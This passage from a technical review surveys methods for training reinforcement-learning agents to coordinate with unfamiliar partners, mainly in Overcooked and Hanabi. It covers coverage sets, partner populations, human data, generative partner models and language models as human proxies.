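Low cross-play scores are still only an indirect sign that the agent has something to learn. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2024), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, start with the agent's policies instead. A coverage set is a set of policies for the agent that contains at least one best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. In the corridor, keeping left, keeping right and stopping form a minimum coverage set, since stopping is the best response to a partner who picks a side by tossing a coin. The ideal population has one partner for each policy in the minimum coverage set.

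Rahman and colleagues' algorithm, L-BRDiv, trains K partners σᵢ together with a designated response πᵢ to each. It maximises Σ J(πᵢ, σᵢ) under the conditions that, for every i and every other j,

J(πⱼ, σᵢ) + τ ≤ J(πᵢ, σᵢ) and J(πᵢ, σⱼ) + τ ≤ J(πᵢ, σᵢ),

where τ is a small positive number. Each response must therefore be the best of the K with its own partner, and must do better with that partner than with any other. The algorithm gives every condition its own penalty weight, a Lagrange multiplier, and keeps adjusting the weights during training, so the designer need not choose them.

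One of their test games shows what this adds. Both players choose A, B or C and receive the reward in the table.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 6 |

A good population has one partner for each action. The partners' scores with their own copies total 22, and the three cross-play scores are 0, 4 and 4, for a total of 8. Replacing the C partner with a second B partner leaves the self-play total at 22 but lowers the cross-play total to 6. Any objective that subtracts a positive multiple of total cross-play from total self-play therefore gives the population with two B partners a higher score. The agent then has no reason to learn C, and earns at most 4 with someone who plays it, instead of the 6 it could have earned. L-BRDiv rejects the duplicate because the two B partners have the same best response. CoMeDi's objective would also find C here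 if α = 1, since it compares a new partner only with the most compatible existing one. C scores 6 − 4 = 2, and a duplicate scores 0.

In the experiments, L-BRDiv found all three responses in this game, while two methods based on minimising cross-play found only two. It also found all four in a game where players meet at one of four corners and some mismatched corners still give a high reward. When mismatched corners gave no reward, every method found all four, and one of the older methods did slightly better because L-BRDiv's partners sometimes wandered on the way. The experiments used only hand-written test partners, no people.

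### The cost of finding every response

An exact search for the minimum coverage set would have to check whether each policy the agent could follow is the best response to some partner. Even the ten-round matching game has far too many policies for that. L-BRDiv therefore looks for K responses, with K chosen in advance. It has to compare every response with every partner, which means 180 conditions for ten partners and 19,800 for a hundred.

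L-BRDiv can also miss members of the set. In a foraging game where two players collect objects together, the set has six members, one for each order of collection. In four runs, L-BRDiv found five of them three times and four once. Rahman and colleagues could count the missing orders because the game is simple enough to analyse by hand. Nobody has such a list for Overcooked, so a designer cannot tell whether K is large enough for that game.

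Sabotage makes the set much larger. A partner might, for example, cooperate only after the agent makes a particular sequence of ten moves. With six actions there are about 60 million such sequences, and each needs its own best response. Rahman and colleagues deliberately do not exclude saboteurs, arguing that a real teammate might behave that way, though in the three-action game they hid the other player's actions so that sabotage could not arise. In a richer game, a designer who wants a manageable set has to assume that people do not require such sequences before cooperating, which is already a judgement about which partners are likely.

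One partner for each best response may also be too few because the agent has to work out from a stranger's behaviour which response the stranger needs. If the only onion-carrier in the population always walks clockwise, the agent may not recognise one who walks the other way. Partners who need the same response but behave differently give the agent practice at recognising that need.

### How close the population must be to real partners

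No finite population will contain an exact copy of every person, so a designer would like to know how much a near match is worth. Villin and colleagues prove a bound on this. They define the distance between two partner policies as

d(σ, σ′) = max over s of Σ |σ(a | s) − σ′(a | s)|,

the total difference in their action probabilities, in the state where that total is largest. Suppose that every real partner lies within a distance ε of some training partner. If the agent follows the maximin policy for the training population, its worst-case reward with real partners is lower than its worst-case reward in training by at most

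εT²r/2,

where T is the number of steps in the game and r is the largest reward in a single step. For an agent that minimises worst-case regret, the regret can rise by at most twice this amount.

The square of T appears because a longer game has more steps at which the partners can diverge, and more reward that each divergence can affect. At each step, two partners at a distance of ε have at most an ε/2 chance of acting differently. Once they do, the rest of the game can go differently too, including the reward from every later step.

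With T = 300, r = 20 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 9,000. Even a pair that delivered a soup at every step would earn only 6,000, so the bound guarantees nothing. To limit the loss to one soup, ε would have to be about 0.00002, meaning that the person and the training partner act differently about once in 90,000 steps. Closer coverage does reduce the possible loss, but a designer cannot use the bound to tell whether a given population is close enough.

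Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound allows. In the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma that Villin and colleagues used, the test partners lay within 0.5 of the training partners. The bound allowed the worst-case reward to fall by up to 11.25, but the maximin agent's worst-case reward did not fall.

The bound is also no higher for the average reward than for the worst case, because every real partner could resemble the most difficult training partner. A designer who wants a good average still needs to know how common each kind of partner is.

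Closely covering every possible partner is infeasible. If a partner chooses between two actions in each of ten states, it takes about ten billion training partners to come within 0.1 of every policy, because the match must be close in all ten states at once. Coverage is feasible only if people use a small part of the space of possible policies and the designer knows roughly which part.

### Partners written as programs

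One way to aim for the human part of the space is to start with descriptions of how people might play. PopGen, published by Teiletche and colleagues in October 2026, does this. A large language model lists many possible styles for a game, such as a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot, then selects the best and writes each as a Python program. Another model watches the program and judges whether its play matches the description. The first model revises the code until enough games pass or it runs out of attempts.

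PopGen measures diversity from the descriptions. It turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, scaled to length 1. The diversity of the population is the average, over all pairs of embeddings e and e′, of

√(2(1 − e · e′)).

The diversity score is 0 for identical descriptions and about 1.41 for unrelated ones. Nonsense would score well on diversity, so another model grades each style's quality out of 15, based on realism, relevance and specificity. In sets of 30 styles, PopGen scored 0.73 for diversity and 12.7 for quality. Asking for each style separately raised quality to 14.5 but lowered diversity to 0.45.

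Teiletche and colleagues tested how many partner styles an agent needs to train with in Overcooked. They always used eight training partners but varied the number of distinct styles among them. With one or two styles, the agent earned about 0 with its worst test partner. From three styles onwards, that score rose sharply, to as much as 39 on average. Adding the fourth style raised the average reward by 34 per cent, and further styles added little. But the agent was tested with only four partners, so the levelling-off may partly reflect how few roles it had to fill.

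Across four games, agents trained with PopGen had the highest average and worst-case rewards. The table compares their worst-case results with CoMeDi's and MEP's.

| Game | PopGen | CoMeDi | MEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting at a landmark | 1.41 | 1.40 | 0.62 |
| Foraging | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Predator and prey | 1.33 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Overcooked | 31.2 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

The Overcooked figure varied greatly across five runs (standard deviation 44.6), so some must have gone badly. The lead in the landmark game is negligible.

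Writing the partners as code seems to matter. The language model also turned the same descriptions into reward functions, which were used to train neural networks. The programs behaved as described in 66 per cent of games and the networks in 43 per cent, and agents trained with the programs scored higher in all four games. Still, the programs did not match their descriptions in about a third of games, so the measured diversity of the text overstates how well the population covers those styles. The test partners were also all programs, written by hand. Whether a language model's descriptions of how people cook resemble how they actually cook remains untested.

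### Partners with blocked states

Other methods change what a partner is rewarded for. Ni and colleagues built their population by adding different random rewards to each self-play run, so one partner might learn to favour handling onions and another handling dishes. Sarkar and colleagues object that someone must first decide which rewards to vary, and that this can be impractical in a complex game.

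State blocking, which Kang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, needs less of this knowledge. The program picks a state s̃ that has already come up in training and blocks it, so that the partner's reward for arriving in state s′ becomes

r − α / (‖s′ − s̃‖ + c),

where ‖s′ − s̃‖ is the distance between the two states and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A single network receives the blocked state as an input and can therefore play many different partners. The final agent spends half its training with these partners and half with copies of itself, and never learns which state is blocked.

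Some states are essential, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate, and blocking them produces a useless partner. The program therefore estimates ΔV, the expected reward lost by blocking each state, and chooses which states to block with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). It starts with β = 0, which makes all states equally likely, and raises it to 1 during training. At β = 1, a state is about a twentieth as likely to be chosen if blocking it reduces expected reward by 3 units as it is if blocking it has no effect on reward.

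Kang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time in Counter Circuit and measured the cross-play score.

| Version | Cross-play score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 168 |
| Penalty only for entering the exact state | 123 |
| All states equally likely throughout | 119 |
| No copies of the agent as partners | 69 |
| No partners with blocked states | 38 |

Most of the gain came from the blocked states, but a population made up only of awkward partners did badly too. Blocking one state at a time worked best in most kitchens, and blocking more usually made the partners too limited. When paired with people, the agent had fewer collisions per delivery than any rival, and participants rated its teamwork as smoother.

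State blocking does not measure cross-play or best responses, and many of its partners probably differ only in the routes they take. Its success suggests that varied movement is more useful in Overcooked than the criticism of action-based diversity implies, as long as the partners remain competent. However, its settings were tuned separately for each environment.

### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

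If much of the benefit comes from unfamiliar situations, a designer could produce those by changing the kitchen. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with a single partner but in a vast range of kitchens. Their generator, which can create billions of kitchens, starts from one of the five standard layouts and moves the onions, plates, pots, serving points and starting positions. In the two layouts with a dividing wall, it always puts the cooks on opposite sides so that the task remains solvable. The method outperformed its rivals in their tests, and they conclude that practice in many settings teaches agents general norms of cooperation. An earlier version of the work, Jha's *InfiniteKitchen* (2024), found that varied kitchens consistently improved self-play agents' results with new partners.

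Training in varied kitchens should remove conventions that depend on a particular layout. For example, always using the top pot fails when the next kitchen's only pot is at the bottom. But a convention that works in every layout can survive. One agent could learn to always pass on the left in corridors, while another, trained in a separate run, learns to always pass on the right, and the two would collide when they met.

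Kang and colleagues' comparison fits this reasoning. Cross-environment cooperation did better than ordinary self-play in all four kitchens but beat FCP only in Coordination Ring. It also trained for 3 billion steps, a hundred times as many as FCP, although that training is meant to prepare it for many kitchens rather than one.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) varied the kitchens and, to a small extent, the partners. The researchers generated 6,000 small kitchens and checked that the cooks could reach everything they needed. The partners were up to eight earlier versions of the agent. For each partner, the program kept a list of the kitchens where the pair scored lowest and returned to those most often.

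When playing with a human proxy, the agent scored higher in all five new test kitchens than agents whose training kitchens were chosen by three other methods. With 20 student volunteers, it did best in every kitchen except the hardest. None of those three agents trained with a deliberately diverse population of partners, so the study does not show that varied kitchens can replace varied partners.

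You and colleagues also found that choosing kitchens by low reward worked better than choosing them by high regret. Chaudhary and colleagues found the reverse when an adversary generated partners, but the two results are compatible. An adversary that seeks low rewards can create a partner who does nothing, whereas You and colleagues' program could only pick from solvable kitchens and partners who had learned alongside the agent. The program also estimated regret crudely, from how far the agent's results exceeded its own predictions, instead of training a best response. You and colleagues acknowledge that low reward can still pick out kitchens too hard to learn from, and that a pool of the agent's past selves does not teach it diverse strategies.

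Varying both seems more promising than relying on kitchens alone, given how well Zhang and colleagues' agent did with people.

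## How human data changes the case

Recorded human play is evidence of which policies are common among people, and artificial partners cannot provide that evidence. The evidence narrows the prior over partner policies and can justify a choice that would otherwise be too risky.

In the corridor game, suppose people keep left with an unknown probability p, and the designer starts by treating all values of p as equally likely. With no data, the agent's best choice is to stop, which earns a reward of 0.6. If the designer watches one person and has the agent keep to the same side, the expected reward is 0.67. Watching ten people raises it to 0.74, and knowing p exactly would raise it only to 0.76.

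In Overcooked, a cloned model has to predict a person's action in every state, but a few dozen recorded games reach only a small fraction of the states. Its predictions in the other states are guesses, so an agent that trains with it may learn to handle mistakes no person would make. The designer has to weigh the risk of relying on this narrow model against that of training with a broad population of partners, most of which may be irrelevant to playing with people.

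### Training for people or for something broader

Rohin Shah described two ways to train a system in his Alignment Newsletter review of the Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) study by Strouse and colleagues. A designer can train it on the task of interest, which in Overcooked means playing with people or models of them, or on a broader task that the designer hopes will include the task of interest. FCP takes the second approach, treating play with people as a special case. Similarly, a developer can train a language model on one task, or train it on internet text and then prompt it to do that task.

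Shah thought recent years had shown the power of the broader approach, but did not consider the question settled. It is often hard to get a broadly trained system to do the task its designer cares about. In Overcooked, an agent trained with a human model could, at least in theory, learn "specific quirks of human gameplay" and use them to work more efficiently, but an FCP agent will not learn them. The preference for "heads" over "tails" is one such quirk.

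Shah also suggested a hybrid, which starts with broad training and then fine-tunes the system on the task of interest. In Carnap's formula, the broad training acts as a prior. Suppose the artificial partners as a group treat left and right alike and count for as much as λ observed people. If 8 of 10 real people keep left, the probability that the next one does is (8 + λ/2) / (10 + λ). That is 0.75 when λ is 2, so the agent should keep left, but 0.56 when λ is 40, so it should still stop. If 80 of 100 people keep left, the probability is 0.71 even when λ is 40. The amount of human data the designer needs therefore depends on λ, the weight given to the artificial partners.

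### Populations of human models

Knott and colleagues ran an early test of whether several human models are better than one. They designed four new kitchens and recorded 28 to 31 games between people in each. They used half the recordings to train 20 cloned models per kitchen. No single person had played enough games to train a separate clone, so the models differed only in their random seeds.

The researchers also built models of human behaviour by hand. Each model lists the jobs that need doing, picks one and walks towards it. Its settings control how far ahead it plans, whether it takes its partner into account, how often it pauses and how readily it steps aside. The hand-built models varied much more than the clones, and because they plan, they could act sensibly in situations absent from the recordings.

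To measure robustness, Knott and colleagues wrote tests that put the agent in an unusual situation with an obvious right response. Some tests concern the state of the kitchen, such as a finished soup left on a counter. Others concern the partner, who might insist on delivering a soup while the agent stands in the way. A third group requires memory, for example to notice that the partner has stopped playing and take over the partner's jobs.

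No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 per cent. A hand-built model with its most capable settings passed 86 per cent of the kitchen tests, 95 per cent of the partner tests and 75 per cent of the memory tests, so higher scores were possible.

Training with 20 clones instead of one improved both the test scores and the average reward, but training with a population of hand-built models instead of one usually made no difference or made the results worse. Knott and colleagues suspected that the hand-built models were so varied that the learning problem became too hard, and thought that a larger network or longer training might help. Their other results support this only in part. Agents that trained with a single hand-built model got very different scores depending on the model, so the differences between models mattered. But scores rose slowly as the hand-built population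 grew to as many as 500 models, which would be surprising if variety were the main problem.

Agents trained with clones generally did better than agents trained with hand-built models, even though the best clones passed only 21 per cent of the kitchen tests, 45 per cent of the partner tests and 29 per cent of the memory tests. The clones' advantage therefore did not come from greater competence. It may have come from their closer resemblance to human play, though the clones were also easier to learn from because they were more like one another.

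### Why average reward and the tests disagreed

Knott and colleagues also tried starting training games from situations in the human recordings. This raised the test scores, but the average reward stayed the same for agents trained with clones and fell for agents trained with hand-built models.

An average score weights each situation by how often it occurs, while the author of a test suite chooses how much weight a rare situation gets. Suppose a partner stops playing in 1 game in 100, and the agent then earns 100 if it takes over and 0 if it doesn't. One agent takes over 30 per cent of the time and earns 100 in every ordinary game. Another takes over 60 per cent of the time but earns only 98 in ordinary games. The first has the higher average, 99.3 against 97.6, although the second scores twice as high on a test where the partner always stops.

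The average reward also depended on the choice of partners. Knott and colleagues measured it with ten clones and ten hand-built models that were not used in training. An agent trained with a similar mixture had a higher average reward than one trained only with clones, but the whole gain came from one kitchen, and the two agents had about the same test scores.

Both measures depend on a prior. Relying on the average means assuming that future partners will resemble the 20 models, and relying on the tests means assuming that their designers thought of the right problems. Knott and colleagues defend the tests by arguing that an agent with many users will eventually meet rare situations that a small trial would miss. That is a strong reason to use the tests if a failure is worse than losing a few points, as it would be with a robot that keeps moving when its partner has fallen.

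### A model that generates human styles

A clone trained on everyone's games tends to blend their styles, and one that sees only the current state cannot maintain a habit. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by giving the model an extra input, z, that represents the partner's style. This is the basis of GAMMA, the method that supplied the generative model for Chaudhary and colleagues' adversarial search.

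GAMMA trains two networks together. An encoder reads a recorded game τ and produces a probability distribution q(z | τ) over 16 numbers. A decoder takes a z drawn from this distribution, along with the game so far, and predicts the player's next action. Training maximises

E[Σ log p(aₜ | z, τₜ)] − β · KL(q(z | τ), N(0, I)),

where aₜ is the player's action at step t, τₜ is the game up to that point, and N(0, I) is a standard bell curve in 16 dimensions. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises the encoder for placing styles far from the bell curve, so that a z drawn at random from the curve should also produce a plausible partner. The designer draws a new z for every training game, and the agent learns to work with whatever partner results.

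The recordings can come from artificial agents, people or both. Artificial play is easy to generate, so Liang and colleagues used a large amount of it to learn the space of styles, then a small amount of human play to find where people lie in that space. They ran the human games through the encoder, averaged the resulting z values to get z̄, and drew training partners from N(z̄, I) instead of N(0, I). They also fine-tuned the model on the human games. This is close to Shah's hybrid, except that they fine-tuned the partner model rather than the agent.

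The new distribution is as wide as the old one, so the human data moves the prior without narrowing it. Centring the prior on the average, z̄, can also give the most common training partners a style that nobody uses. For example, if half of all people had a value of 2 on one of the 16 numbers and the other half had −2, z̄ would be 0 for that number.

Fine-tuning on too little human data can make the model worse. In an early round of tests with people, Liang and colleagues had only 11 human games for training in the harder of their two kitchens. The agent scored 34 there when they fine-tuned the whole model and 104 when they fine-tuned only the decoder. They attributed the lower score to overfitting, which a larger β largely prevented in later simulations.

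### The study with 80 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 80 people online to play one-minute games with nine agents, in random order. The games took place in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The second, which Chaudhary and colleagues later used, has both onions and tomatoes, and adding the wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The agents that used human data learned from 20 to 50 recorded games.

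| Source of training partners | Human data | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP population | No | 26 | 34 |
| GAMMA fitted to FCP population | No | 58 | 65 |
| CoMeDi population | No | 57 | 27 |
| GAMMA fitted to CoMeDi population | No | 72 | 35 |
| MEP population | No | 76 | 64 |
| GAMMA fitted to MEP population | No | 81 | 88 |
| One cloned human model | Yes | 54 | 85 |
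| GAMMA fitted to human play | Yes | 60 | 78 |
| GAMMA fitted to MEP population, shifted towards human play | Yes | 91 | 93 |

Training with human data alone did not reliably beat training with diverse artificial partners alone. The agent trained with a clone of human players scored well below the MEP agent in Counter Circuit but well above it in Multi-strategy Counter. Multi-strategy Counter offers a choice of soups, and an artificial population can miss one of them. CoMeDi's partners never learned to use tomatoes, and GAMMA could not generate partners that cooked with tomatoes from recordings in which no one did.

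The agent that combined the two sources scored highest in both kitchens. The paper's text gives the agent's lead over the strongest rivals as 60 and 43 per cent, but the table of scores implies about 20 and 9 per cent. In Multi-strategy Counter, the agent's lead over the one trained with a clone was not statistically significant (p = 0.426).

Comparing the last "No" row with the last row of the table gives the best estimate of what human data adds, because both agents used GAMMA with the same artificial population. Human data raised the score by 10 points in Counter Circuit (about 2.8 standard errors) and 5 points in Multi-strategy Counter (about 1.2). The true uncertainty is probably larger, because p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹³ raise the same doubt about repeated measurements as in the GOAT study. A benefit is therefore plausible in Counter Circuit but unproven in Multi-strategy Counter.

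The study also reverses an earlier result. Strouse and colleagues found that people made more deliveries with FCP than with an agent trained with a clone, but here the agent trained with a clone scored more than twice as much as FCP in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues' FCP population had 24 partners from 8 seeds, compared with 96 from 32 seeds in the original, and they trained the final agent for about a tenth as long. This suggests that a comparison between human data and diversity can depend on how much effort goes into each.

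### Assuming that people have preferences

A designer without recordings may still know something general about people, for example that they don't always pursue the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* builds this knowledge into the partner population. In one of its kitchens, players can make onion or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is always more efficient. Every partner in an FCP population learned to make only onion soup. When a person went for tomatoes, the FCP agent added onions to the same pot and spoiled the soup.

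The remedy, hidden-utility self-play, gives each partner a private reward in addition to the game's own. The private reward is

R(s, a, b) = Σ wₖ · φₖ(s, a, b),

where φₖ records whether event k happened, such as someone picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and wₖ is how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. The program draws the weights at random. It then trains a partner to maximise its private reward, together with a teammate that maximises the ordinary score. Many weights lead to the same behaviour, so the program keeps only partners whose event counts differ clearly. These make up half of a pool of 36, and the other half are MEP partners that pursue the ordinary score.

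The researchers prove that, for any partner policy that depends only on the current state, some private reward can account for it. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because a reward that is always zero makes every policy optimal. The choices that matter in practice are which events the designer lists and which weights the program can draw, and they amount to a prior over human preferences.

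With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the hidden-utility agent scored 278, while the FCP and MEP agents scored 16 and 20. In three onion-only kitchens, with partners cloned from human play, it was clearly better than the MEP agent in only one. The researchers attribute the small difference to the clones' narrow range of play.

They then tested the agents with 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, then tried to score as much as possible. The volunteers clearly preferred the hidden-utility agent. In a kitchen with several kinds of order, it scored 383, while the other three agents scored between 317 and 324. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, it was the only agent that ever correctly added a tomato to a pot someone else had started. When people chose onions, it scored about the same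 as FCP (340 against 344).

None of these rivals had trained on human data, so the study does not show whether assumed preferences can replace recorded ones. The two could be combined. The researchers suggest estimating the distribution of private rewards from human play, which would replace the random weights with ones based on evidence.

### How far the results depend on Overcooked

Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners, nearly all of which test agents in the kitchens where they trained. This suits cloned models, because a designer can record people in the kitchen where the agent will work. In other kitchens, the recordings may be of little use. When Zhang and colleagues tested agents in 100 new kitchens, all the methods that trained agents in a single kitchen failed. Their own agent, which had trained in many kitchens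 without human data, still predicted people's movements better than chance. It was more accurate with people who scored well, so some of what it learned from artificial partners carried over to competent humans.

The hint-giving card game Hanabi provides a different test because its players rely heavily on conventions. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from a website. They released only 1,858 and 1,221 of these, respectively, to see what others could do with little human data. As test partners, they used human proxies, which they trained on the full collection to imitate human play and then improved by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from human play.

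| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a clone | Full collection | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| FCP | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| The clone itself | Released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |

A human model trained on 1,858 two-player games beat a broad population by a wide margin, but one trained on 1,221 three-player games had almost no advantage. The small clone was a terrible player, mostly because a team that makes three mistakes scores zero, but it was still a useful training partner.

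Off-belief learning did better than the agent trained with the small clone, although it used neither human data nor a diverse population. It teaches agents to interpret a hint by its literal content rather than by a private code, which removes the arbitrary conventions that self-play produces. A good assumption about how partners communicate helped more here than a small sample of their play. A designer training with a clone needed somewhere between 1,858 and 101,096 games to beat off-belief learning.

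These results probably overstate the benefit of human data. The test partners came from the same collection as the best agent's training partner, and everyone in that collection followed one community's written conventions, so a model of some players predicted the others well. The FCP result also comes from a single training run. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies still need testing against real people.

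### Language models as a source of human data

Language models have learned a lot about people from text, so one might stand in for human players or for recordings of them. Dizdarević and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, on Hanabi. It averaged 5.4 with the two-player proxies, and 9.9 when its instructions included a description of the community's conventions. With three players, the description made little difference: the model scored 14.4 and 14.6, both higher than the agents trained with the released games. Each score comes from only 100 games, and DeepSeek-R1 is now far behind the best models.

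Language models can also be poor imitations of people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models with human players. People cooperated in 56 per cent of decisions when they kept the same partner and 29 per cent when their partners changed. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions. Phi showed the opposite of the human pattern, cooperating in 28 per cent of decisions with a fixed partner and 50 per cent with changing partners. An agent that trained with models like these would learn to expect too much cooperation from strangers. But the models might imitate people better in a common-payoff game, where nobody gains by betrayal.

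Another option is to extract rules from human play and give them to a language model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, had 96 people play 3,456 rounds of a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each player could speed up or slow down, for a small penalty. The first to cross earned a bonus, and a collision brought both players a large penalty. Both players do badly if they fail to agree on who goes first, though this is not a common-payoff game either.

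The researchers took moments from the recorded rounds and asked five language models what they would do next. Without guidance, three models raised the estimated risk of collision without becoming more likely to cross first, and one was safer than people but yielded too often. Asking the models to infer the other player's intention did not help, and telling them to avoid risk made them too cautious.

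Yang and colleagues compared the successful human rounds with the unsuccessful ones. In successful rounds, it became clear early who would go first, one player yielded when the other claimed priority, and the player with the advantage in speed or position usually went first. Adding these principles to the instructions improved coordination in all five models. For live play, the researchers trained small, fast policies to reproduce the improved behaviour. Paired with people, these policies scored nearly four times as much as a baseline strategy and 43 per cent more than pairs of people did. The principles may transfer to other crossings more easily than a clone would, because they don't depend on the exact positions in the recordings. But they still came from thousands of rounds of human play in this one game.
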